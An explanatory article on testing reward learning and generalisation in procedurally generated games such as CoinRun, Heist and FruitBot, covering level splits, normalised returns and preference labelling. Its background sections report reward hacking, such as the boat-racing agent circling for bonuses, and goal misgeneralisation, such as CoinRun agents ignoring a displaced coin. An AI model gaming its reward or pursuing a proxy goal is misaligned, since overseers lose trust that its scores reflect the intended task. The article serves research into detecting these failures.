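# Procedurally generated games as tests of reward learning and generalisation

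## Background: rewards, learned rewards and generated levels

Procedurally generated games are video games in which a program builds each level from a random number, called a seed, instead of a designer making it by hand. Machine learning researchers began using them in the late 2010s because they provide an almost unlimited number of levels that share the same rules but differ in layout, objects and appearance. An experimenter can train a system on some levels and test it on others to measure how much of what it learned carries over. Most of this work studies skill, while a smaller part studies goals, including both the goals people try to convey to a system through their judgements and the goals the system ends up pursuing.

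### Reinforcement learning

These studies use reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent interacts with an environment, here a game, in a series of time steps. At each step it receives an observation, usually the image on the screen, and takes an action such as jumping or moving left. The game then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. A neural network called the policy chooses the actions. It takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each available action, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one playthrough, from the starting state to death, success or a time limit. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode.

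*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game designed for experiments on generalisation. The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles in between, some of them moving, kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive one for taking the coin. The episode ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. Since the agent receives either the full reward or none, the average return over many levels measures how often it got the coin.

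During training, most algorithms maximise a discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. The agent therefore gets a higher return by collecting the same reward sooner. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin 500 steps away (about the longest that a perfect player needs) counts for roughly 0.61 of a coin collected immediately.

Even a game's true reward, the one its designers wrote, can be a poor measure of what people would call playing well. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviews how researchers use old Atari games as test problems. It notes that an agent can sometimes maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would take to be the point of the game.

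### Rewards learned from judgements

Outside games the difficulty is greater, because often there is no score at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task will often reward behaviour the person didn't want. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, for instance when the robot's body is very different from a human's. A person could also score the agent's every move, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch.

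The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict a person's judgements. Three processes run at the same time. The policy plays and trains on the reward that the model predicts. A person compares pairs of segments, which are clips one or two seconds long, and says which is better. The reward model trains to make its predicted rewards agree with those preferences. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward.

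Where no true reward exists, though, nobody can check numerically whether the reward model is right. In games, the score can serve as the true reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, hid the score from the agent and used it afterwards to grade the result. In most of their experiments, a program also replaced the human judge, generating preferences by comparing the true reward of two segments. Such scripted preferences are easy to generate and let experimenters run many more trials, but they leave out whatever is peculiar to human judgement.

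### Generated levels and memorisation

Atari games have a weakness as tests: an agent can reach a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions, as Machado and colleagues point out. This is possible because the original console had no source of random numbers, so each game starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. They recommended adding randomness to the controls. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, considered that kind of remedy superficial, since the agent still meets nearly identical states repeatedly. Similarly, a reward model that has only scored play from one fixed set of screens may be recognising those screens rather than evaluating the play.

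A level generator removes the repetition. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) presents one for a game modelled on the dungeons of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player must fetch a key and leave through a door. The program lays out a maze, removes some of the walls at random, puts the player on a random empty tile, and then places the key, the door and the enemies far from the player. In CoinRun, the same seed always produces the same level, and there are 2^32 seeds, more than four billion. Experiments are therefore repeatable, and in practice they never run out of levels.

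Justesen and colleagues showed how badly an agent can fail without this variety. They trained policies on a single hand-made level of the Zelda game, where the policies averaged 6.97 points out of a possible 8. On three of the four other hand-made levels, the same policies did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random. On unseen generated levels at the highest difficulty, they averaged 0.51 out of a possible 6.87, whereas policies trained for the same number of steps on generated levels averaged 3.56. The second group still did much worse on most of the hand-made levels, which did not closely resemble the generated ones. Training on generated levels teaches an agent to cope with whatever the generator varies, but the agent can still memorise whatever stays constant, such as the coin's position at the far right of every CoinRun level.

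### Three separate questions

That detail is the reason for keeping apart three questions which are easy to run together.

One question is whether the policy plays well on unseen levels. Experimenters measure this with the generalisation gap, which is the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen levels. In CoinRun, a large gap means that the agent reaches the coin on levels it has trained on but dies on new ones.

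Another question is whether the reward model, if there is one, scores play correctly on unseen levels. A sound reward model for CoinRun would rate a segment in which the character takes the coin above one in which it falls onto an obstacle, whatever the scenery. But a model could get most comparisons right for a bad reason. Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick trained reward models on recorded play from CoinRun and three other generated games for their unfinished project report, *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*. The predicted reward tended to be negative early in an episode and to rise over time, so they suspected that the models had learned little except to rate later moments higher. Such a rule will agree with the true reward quite often in a game where good players survive longer.

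A policy can have a small generalisation gap without pursuing the intended goal. A CoinRun agent that always runs to the right-hand end will collect the coin on every ordinary level it can survive, seen or unseen, so its gap may be close to zero even though its goal is "run to the end" and not "take the coin". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls "run to the end" a proxy goal, meaning one that requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in some new situations. The two goals can be told apart only on a distinguishing level, where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward under the intended one. In CoinRun, that is a level with the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end. More levels from the ordinary generator will not help, because it always puts the coin there.

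Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. A reward model may score unseen play perfectly while the policy trained on it still runs past the coin. Or the reward model itself may have learned to reward reaching the end of the level, because segments from ordinary levels give it no way to distinguish the coin from the wall beside it. Many published experiments address skill, and several careful ones address wrongly learned goals, but very few have tested a learned reward in generated games.

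### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking is scoring high on the reward used in training while failing at what that reward was meant to capture. The standard example is an agent in a boat-racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order: J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where Jᵢ(π) is the average return of policy π under reward i. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner, but its reward counts only one of them, the attic. The robot earns 1 point for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, while the owner values the clean attic at 1 and the other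 two rooms at 2.

Almost all pairs of rewards are hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that may choose their actions at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. This is worrying for reward models, which are always approximate, but the definition is deliberately strict. Two rewards count as hackable if any change of policy would raise one and lower the other, even though training may never find that change. A later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (2024), uses a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the stand-in reward earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation.

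Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the best-known case by moving the coin in CoinRun; their agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They distinguish this failure from exploitation of a badly chosen reward by the agent's score, which is high when the agent exploits a faulty reward but low when it pursues a misgeneralised goal.

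Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation can look identical on screen. Suppose a policy runs past a displaced coin to the end wall. This is reward hacking if the policy was trained on a faulty reward model that rewards touching the wall, because the run earns a high return under that model. It is goal misgeneralisation if the policy was trained on the true reward, under which the run earns nothing. Video alone cannot distinguish the two, so an experimenter has to record the return under the training reward as well as under the true one. Both failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

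In goal misgeneralisation, unlike ordinary failure, the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles and followed the partner, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was receiving. It would have received a higher total reward by doing nothing. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise, they count the failure as one of capability. On their account, ascribing a goal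 to an agent describes its behaviour and does not imply that the network contains a desire or a representation of the goal.

### A short history

Work on generated levels accelerated in 2018, when Justesen and colleagues published their experiments in June and OpenAI released CoinRun in December. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) included CoinRun in a suite of sixteen generated games, which most later studies used. In 2020 Makiievskyi and colleagues, at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, made what appears to be the first attempt to test reward learning on Procgen, but did not complete it. Langosco and colleagues released the first version of their CoinRun study in 2021 under the name "objective robustness failure", and later adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah and colleagues. By 2025 researchers had turned to prevention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents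 on levels selected for high regret, meaning levels where the policy's return falls furthest short of the best achievable. These agents were less prone to pursue the proxy goal than agents trained on a fixed mixture of levels, though not immune to it.

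## Choosing a game and splitting its levels

Most experiments on generalisation in generated games use the Procgen Benchmark and follow the protocol its designers recommended. A study of learned rewards can follow the same protocol, but the game must meet more requirements than it would in a study of skill. This is because a reward model can only learn from what varies between levels, and the way a game gives reward affects how easily researchers can mistake a bad reward model for a good one.

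### How a generator builds a level

A level's seed determines a stream of pseudo-random numbers, which the generator uses for all its random choices. Procgen's designers, Cobbe and colleagues, made all sixteen games deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The enemies in Chaser, a game inspired by *Ms. Pac-Man*, seem to turn at random, but their turns also follow from the level's seed.

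The program then lays out the walls, caves or platforms. For mazes, Procgen uses Kruskal's algorithm. The program begins with a grid of cells, each walled off from its neighbours. It checks the walls one at a time and removes a wall only if no route yet joins the cells on either side. At the end, exactly one route joins any two cells. In the game Maze, where a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, the grid ranges from 3×3 to 25×25. Chaser's generator starts with the same kind of maze, then removes more walls until no dead ends remain.

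CaveFlyer and Jumper generate caves with a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to the state of its neighbours. A typical version fills the grid at random with rock and open space, then repeatedly changes each cell to match most of its neighbours. This removes isolated specks and merges the remaining rock into cave walls. In CaveFlyer, the player steers a spaceship through the tunnels. Jumper is a platform game about a rabbit looking for a carrot, but its automaton starts from a maze-like pattern. Its generator also roughens long vertical walls, because the player climbs on irregular ledges and a smooth wall could make the level impossible. Climber and Ninja are simpler platform games whose generators add one reachable platform after another.

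Once the layout exists, the program places the objects. It usually picks uniformly among the valid positions, subject to rules that differ by game. In Heist, the player must collect coloured keys to open the locks in front of a gem, and the generator places locks and keys only in solvable arrangements. In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders, nothing may start next to the player. Climber's generator puts monsters near platforms with a fixed probability, except where a monster would block the only way up. The program also chooses images for the characters, obstacles and background, and some games have more images to choose from than others.

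These rules also determine what stays the same in every level. In Ninja, the mushroom that earns the reward is always at the end of the level, and in Climber, the last platform always holds a star. Listing these constants before training is useful because each could become part of a proxy goal.

### Procgen's specification and protocol

All sixteen games give the agent a 64×64 colour image and accept the same 15 actions, though Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, counted only between 4 and 11 actions with distinct effects per game. The designers believe that more than 99% of levels in each game can be solved, though the generators don't strictly guarantee it. A single processor core runs thousands of steps per second, including image rendering. By default the games require little or no memory, so a policy that sees only the current image does about as well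 as one that remembers earlier ones.

Each game has an easy and a hard setting, which draw levels from different distributions. Levels within each setting still vary widely in difficulty. To measure generalisation, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting. They trained most of their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. For one game, a hard run took about 24 GPU hours and 60 CPU hours, while an easy run took about 3 GPU hours. The easy setting has therefore become common, especially in studies that need many runs.

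Later papers vary in how they define the protocol. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps for the hard setting. Readers comparing hard-setting scores between papers should check both numbers first, since the number of training levels strongly affects the result.

Papers also differ in how they choose test levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trained agents on levels 0 to 199 and tested them only on levels from 200 onwards. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same 200 training levels but drew test levels from all easy levels, including those 200. The overlap hardly matters in practice, because if a generator accepts about four billion seeds, a random test level has roughly a 1 in 20 million chance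 of being a training level. It matters more that some Procgen results do not measure performance on unseen levels at all. For example, the main Procgen scores in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) are returns on the 200 training levels.

A study with a reward model trains two networks, which complicates the split. If the segments used to fit the reward model come from the same 200 levels used to train the policy, the reward model doesn't have to score an unfamiliar layout until the final test. Three separate ranges of seeds avoid this: one for the segments, one for training the policy, and one reserved for the final test. A fourth range is useful for choosing settings such as the learning rate, because picking the best of many runs by their scores on the final test levels in effect fits the choice to those levels. Generating extra levels takes little computation, so there is little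 reason to limit their number.

### Measuring the gap

Returns in different games have different scales, and so do the gaps between them. A perfect player of CoinRun earns 10 points per level and a perfect player of BigFish earns 40. To combine games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return R to a normalised return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is the highest return a player can achieve in practice. For most games it follows from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, the designers generated many levels and averaged the best achievable reward. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of an agent trained for 8 billion steps. To find R_min, they trained a policy with its view of the screen blacked out and recorded its return. A normalised return of 0 therefore corresponds to playing blind, and a return of 1 to near-perfect play.

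R_min in CoinRun is 5 out of 10, so even a policy that sees nothing gets the coin in about half the levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right.

Heist gives a clear example of a gap. Taking the gem earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. Keshari trained agents with PPO on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps and found average returns of 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. The gap is 6.94 − 3.00 = 3.94 points. The constants for easy Heist are R_min = 3.5 and R_max = 10, so the normalised returns are

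(6.94 − 3.5) / (10 − 3.5) = 0.53 on training levels, and

(3.00 − 3.5) / (10 − 3.5) = −0.08 on unseen levels,

a normalised gap of 0.61. In other words, the agents took the gem in about 69% of the levels they had trained on and in 30% of new ones.

The two returns contain information that the gap leaves out. An agent that pressed buttons at random averaged 3.15 on the same unseen Heist levels, so the trained agents were no better than chance there after 25 million steps. Returns of 9.94 and 6.00 would give the same gap of 3.94 but describe a much better player. A small gap can also mislead. Keshari's CoinRun agents, which trained for only 8 million steps, had a gap of 0.02, but their return on unseen levels was just 5.72, or 0.14 after normalisation. The gap was small because they had learned little on any level. Keshari therefore recommends reporting the return of random play on both sets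 of levels next to every gap.

Results also depend on whether the test program samples actions from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable action. In Miner, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play averaged 1.17. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action did better, at 25.79 against 22.89. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects and found that all eleven that tested on unseen levels sampled actions, nine of them without an explicit choice in the test code. Existing Procgen scores are therefore largely comparable in this respect, but a new study that always takes the most probable action could report a failure caused by the test program. The choice of unseen levels also adds noise. When Keshari retested the same Heist agents on three random draws of test levels,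 the p-value for a difference in return between two kinds of network ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference passed the usual 0.05 threshold depended on the draw.

Keshari's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and most of its agents trained for less time than the protocol recommends. Weakly trained policies spread their probabilities over many actions, which makes the choice of rule matter more than it does for strong policies. The Heist result seems more general, since Keshari notes that the curve for unseen levels in the original Procgen paper also ends near 2 points in the easy setting.

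### What the first experiments found

The first large measurements came from CoinRun. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of the game, and one agent on a new random level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on unseen levels than on familiar ones, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent that never saw the same level twice did best, after training on about two million levels.

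The Procgen experiments, first published in 2019, extended this to all sixteen games with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. They recommend training on 500 levels, which is near the point where generalisation begins. At that size, differences between methods are visible, but a standard agent will usually show a large gap.

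In many games, once the number of training levels passed a certain point, agents trained on more levels also scored higher on the training levels themselves. In most machine learning, training performance falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. The researchers' explanation is that generated levels range from easy to difficult, so a larger set gives the agent a more gradual increase in difficulty, and what it learns on some training levels helps it on the rest.

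Another experiment removed the random choice of levels. The agent started every episode on the same first level and moved on to the next in a fixed order whenever it succeeded. A failure ended the episode. An episode could have continued indefinitely, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. This setup resembles training on an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores collapsed when the researchers put the levels in random order. The agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, although their scores had risen steadily during training. The best-known experiments on reward learning from preferences used Atari games, so their success is weak evidence about how a learned reward works on new levels.

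Larger networks did better. The researchers compared Nature-CNN, a small network often used for Atari, with three sizes of a deeper network, IMPALA-CNN, whose convolutional layers had one, two or four times the basic number of channels. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train on the Procgen games, and each increase in the size of IMPALA-CNN improved both learning speed and the return on unseen levels.

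In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap with each of four techniques from image recognition: penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training, covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours, and normalising the network's internal signals. Combining three of them was only slightly better than using the best one alone. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any single one of them. These experiments measured the coin score on ordinary levels, so they are evidence about the agent's skill, not its goals.

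### What has improved since

By 2021 several methods scored well above plain PPO on unseen levels. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compared eight of them after the standard 25 million steps on 200 easy levels, with PPO's score set to 100. The paper's own method, IDAAC, scored 163.7 on unseen levels and 132.2 on training levels. On unseen levels, an earlier method that alters the images during training scored 139.7, and prioritised level replay, which chooses the levels the agent can learn most from, scored 128.3. IDAAC improved scores proportionally more on unseen levels than on training levels, so it did more than make the agent learn faster.

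Trumpp and colleagues found a simpler improvement in 2025, after a programming mistake removed most of one layer of their IMPALA-CNN and the agent still played well. That layer receives every visual feature at every position on the screen. In a network of twice the basic width, it holds 73% of the 1.44 million parameters. The researchers replaced its input with the average of each feature over the whole screen, which reduced the network to about 410,000 parameters. Their largest network of this kind scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN they tested, with 35% fewer parameters.

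Averaging over the screen makes a network less sensitive to where things are. Trumpp and colleagues shifted the player and the other characters by a few pixels against a fixed background and found that the new network's action probabilities changed much less than the old one's. The gains were largest in games where the camera doesn't follow the player. In CoinRun and Ninja, where it does, the old network did better early in training, but this advantage largely disappeared in the hard setting. A reward model takes the same images as input and could use the same design, but these experiments didn't test whether that would help it score play correctly on new levels.

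The improvement is uneven across games. As late as 2026, Keshari trained PPO for 25 million steps on 200 Heist levels and found no transfer to unseen levels. This shows that an ordinary PPO agent, of the kind someone might use to test a reward model, can fail completely on unseen levels even with the true reward. The experiment did not include the stronger methods, so they may still work on Heist. A study that uses an ordinary PPO agent needs to train it on the true reward first and check that it learns to play unseen levels. Otherwise, a poor result with a learned reward may not be caused by the reward.

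### How good scores mislead

Training levels and unseen levels come from the same generator, so a small gap between an agent's scores on them gives no information about how it would perform in situations the generator cannot produce. Some researchers have gone beyond the ordinary Procgen test by building modified versions of CoinRun, Maze and Heist that create such situations, and others by holding back whole games or testing on levels designed by people.

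Variation in appearance can also undermine the test. With only 200 levels, a network may be able to identify a level from its background and use what it has memorised about that level. Raileanu and Fergus illustrated the problem with two levels of Ninja. Both open with the same platforms and bombs in the same places, and the correct move in both is to go right. But one level has a black background and takes a trained agent 24 steps, while the other has a blue background and takes 50.

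PPO trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the discounted return from the current state. It uses this prediction to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. Both Ninja levels give 10 points at the end. With γ = 0.999, the correct value at the start is 10 × 0.999^24 = 9.76 for the short level and 10 × 0.999^50 = 9.51 for the long one. Because the end of the level is off the screen, the network can predict both values correctly only by associating black backgrounds with short levels. The policy and the value function usually share most of one network, so features learned for this purpose also influence the choice of actions, even though they are useless on a new level.

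Raileanu and Fergus tested this explanation by varying the number of training levels from 200 to 10,000. Agents trained on more levels played unseen levels better but predicted values less accurately at the end of training, as expected if accurate predictions depended on memorising. In one Ninja level, the predictions of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line during the episode, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps remained. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow a line. Their method, IDAAC, gives the value function its own network and trains the policy network to produce features from which another network cannot tell which of two moments came first.

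A reward model can similarly learn to give black backgrounds higher scores if the segments from levels with those backgrounds happen to contain better play. This is an inference from the value function, because these experiments did not involve reward models. Scoring the same play under different backgrounds is an easy way to check it.

Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) built a game on a 5×5 grid with one goal square and one lava square. Reaching the goal earned +1, stepping into the lava earned −1, and running out of time after 50 steps earned 0. They counted the lava as a catastrophe and a timeout as an acceptable failure. Yet an agent that reaches the goal in 90% of levels and times out in the rest has the same average return, 0.90, as one that reaches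 the goal in 95% and steps into the lava in 5%.

The researchers trained standard agents, which learned to estimate the return of each possible action, until their performance stopped improving. Even agents trained on 1,000 levels sometimes entered the lava on unseen levels, although they had met lava throughout training and could perform perfectly on the training levels. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained agents reduced these failures. Adding a second network, the blocker, also reduced them by preventing actions that it predicted would lead straight into the lava. But with more than 100 training levels, agents with the blocker solved fewer levels than those without it, probably because it blocked too many actions.

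Neither result carried over straightforwardly to a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels and let them vote on each action, but this did not significantly reduce deaths. The likely reason is that a CoinRun character makes its fatal mistake several steps before it dies, and once it has jumped it can no longer avoid the lava. Disagreement between the agents' value functions helped predict a death one step ahead when they had trained on only 10 levels, but it helped less over longer periods or with more training levels. In this version of the game, an agent lost 5 points whether it died or ran out of time, so average reward could not distinguish the two. Researchers who care about the difference have to count deaths, timeouts and successes separately.

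### What a reward-learning study needs from a game

Procgen's designers wanted games that test skill, but testing a reward model adds further requirements. Speed matters more, because each version of the reward model needs a new policy and each comparison needs several runs. The experimenter must be able to edit the generator, since distinguishing levels don't occur in the ordinary distribution. The true reward should include penalties as well as gains, so that the reward model has to recognise bad play and not just the absence of success. Finally, the reward should not simply track survival, because a reward model could then do well by rating later moments higher, a shortcut that Makiievskyi and colleagues suspected in their models.

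The Procgen games differ greatly in the last two respects, as the descriptions and constants given by Cobbe and colleagues show.

| Game | What earns reward | What a mistake costs | R_min to R_max (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Taking the coin | Death ends the episode | 5 to 10 |
| Maze | Reaching the cheese | Time | 5 to 10 |
| Heist | Taking the gem | Time | 3.5 to 10 |
| Miner | Each diamond, and more for leaving by the exit | A falling boulder or diamond ends the episode | 1.5 to 13 |
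| BigFish | Each smaller fish eaten, and more for outgrowing all the others | A larger fish eats the player and ends the episode | 1 to 40 |
| Plunder | Each enemy ship hit | Hitting a friendly ship uses up much of the remaining time | 4.5 to 30 |
| FruitBot | Each fruit, and more for reaching the end | Collecting anything else subtracts reward | −1.5 to 32.4 |

FruitBot is the only Procgen game with a negative reward. About half the objects in it are fruit and half are not, and the penalty for a wrong object is larger than the reward for a right one. Rewards and penalties can occur at any point in the episode, so timing alone is a poor guide to which of two segments is better. BigFish is much less suitable, because a fish that stays alive keeps eating and the return grows with the length of the episode. CoinRun, Maze and Heist are also less suitable, because their only reward comes at the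 very end of a successful episode. A model that simply scores later segments higher would rank the rewarded segment correctly, and most other pairs of segments contain no reward. These three games remain useful for testing goals, because the object the agent should reach is obvious.

Editing Procgen requires changing its C++ code. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a language model write JavaScript copies of all sixteen Procgen games. Each copy is a single file, which a user can change by describing the change in a sentence or two. The same file runs in a web browser, so people can play the game that the agent trains on. In training, the copies ran about 2.25 times as fast as the originals on the same machine. However, some images differ from the originals, and agents have 8 actions by default instead of 15, so scores on the copies are not comparable with published Procgen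 results and the published constants may not apply. An automatic check confirms that each game produces proper images and that the same actions always lead to the same images. It doesn't check whether the reward is what the experimenter intended, so a reward-learning study would need to check that first.

MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds written in Python, is the easiest of the older alternatives to edit. In most of its tasks, the agent has to reach a goal square or use an object, and an experimenter can write a new generator in a few dozen lines. The standard reward for success is 1 minus a deduction that grows with the number of steps taken, so a longer episode earns less and reward is not tied to survival. Failure earns 0 whether the agent walks into lava or runs out of time, so an experimenter who wants penalties has to add them, as Kenton and colleagues did in their own gridworld.

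GVG-AI, the framework Justesen and colleagues used for their generated *Zelda* levels, defines each game's rules in a short text file, and a rule can add or subtract points. It therefore suits experiments that change the reward while keeping the levels the same. However, it is slow, because it is a Java program originally built for competitions between planning algorithms, which need far less play than a network needs to train. Avalon, a 2022 suite of tasks in generated three-dimensional worlds, has a reward that rises when the agent eats and falls when it gets hurt. This reward includes penalties but is tied to survival by design. Three-dimensional worlds also take longer to simulate than a grid and are harder to edit precisely.

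The fastest recent suites use JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs to run on graphics processors. This lets the game and the policy run on the same chip, with thousands of copies of the game running in parallel. In speed tests for *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), 2,000 copies on one graphics processor took by far the least time per copy to run 10 million steps. A single JAX game on an ordinary processor was sometimes slower than the standard Python version, so the advantage depends on running many copies. Gridworlds of this kind include XLand-MiniGrid and Craftax, which *PuzzleJAX* (2025) cites as earlier work.

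The speed comes with restrictions on the generator. According to the optimisation guide in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026), the size of every array must be fixed when JAX compiles the program. An experimenter therefore has to set the maximum grid size and number of objects in advance, and fill the unused space with blanks. Moving the goal or recolouring a wall is easy within these limits, but a generator that adds rooms until some condition holds needs more careful rewriting.

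The JAX suite *Octax* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2025) runs classic arcade games rather than gridworlds, by emulating an early game system on graphics processors. The games provide images and vary considerably, but they have no generator to supply separate training and unseen levels. *JAXenstein* (2026) can turn a two-dimensional gridworld into a first-person view, so an experimenter could test whether a reward model trained on another view of a level still works in first person.

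No suite has all of these advantages, so the choice depends on which error the study most needs to detect. FruitBot suits a test of whether the reward model recognises both good and bad play in unfamiliar scenery. A JAX gridworld suits a study that needs hundreds of trained policies and exact control over the goal's position. However, many gridworlds show the agent a diagram of the level with no decorative background, so a reward model that works on new diagrams may still fail in a game where it has to ignore scenery.

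## Producing the preferences

To learn a reward from preferences, researchers need clips of recorded play and a judge to compare them. The judge can be a person or a program with access to the true reward. The choice of clips matters as much as the choice of judge, because even a perfect judge's preferences reveal nothing about events the clips don't show.

### Scripted preferences

A program produces a scripted preference by adding up the true reward in each of two segments and marking the one with the higher total as better. If the totals are equal, it records a tie. These labels are cheap, easy to check and free of human error, so if the reward model turns out badly, the experimenter can look for the cause in the training or the choice of segments.

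However, the program misses anything that the true reward leaves out. In CoinRun, dying and standing still both earn 0, so a scripted comparison between them is a tie. Christiano and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in Atari. They hid the end of each game from the agent, because a game that stops when the player dies reveals information about the task. In all but one of the games, their program then counted the end of a game as a penalty, which the reward model had to learn from the comparisons. A CoinRun study could do the same, but its scripted preferences would then follow a slightly different reward from the game's.

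### Human preferences

In the human experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers discarded pairs that contractors couldn't compare. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The researchers collected 700 comparisons for a simulated robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game, and collecting them took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run.

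Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers therefore chose roughly the length at which this proportional growth began.

They also tried to choose informative pairs by training three reward models, drawing ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asking about those for which the models' predictions differed most. This made results worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it in their experiments and chose clips at random.

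The full schedule used by Ibarz and colleagues had 6,800 labels per game. The judge, usually a program, compared 500 pairs of clips before main training and another 6,300 during it, at a decreasing rate. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The researchers estimated that a person could provide 750 labels an hour, so the full schedule would take about nine hours. They also tested schedules with 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels.

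Their agents began by imitating an expert player, so the first clips already showed some competent play. In some experiments, the researchers also paired each early clip with a random clip from the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better. This added 1,000 labels to the first 500 without any further judging. The extra labels helped in three games where an agent rarely finds reward by chance, but hurt in Breakout, where the expert played poorly.

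### How human preferences differ from scripted ones

Ibarz and colleagues measured human labelling error rates of 5% to 10% in their experiments. When they added errors to scripted labels at similar rates, performance fell little in most games but considerably in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An experimenter can imitate this kind of error by reversing a share of the scripted labels at random.

Other differences are systematic, and random reversals don't reproduce them. The contractors hired by Ibarz and colleagues preferred clips of *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the character stayed alive, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent trained on their preferences was passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Such preferences sometimes help, as in the racing game *Enduro*, where Christiano and colleagues found that people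 rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Their agent did better than one trained by a similar method on the true reward, which had trouble learning to pass cars through random exploration.

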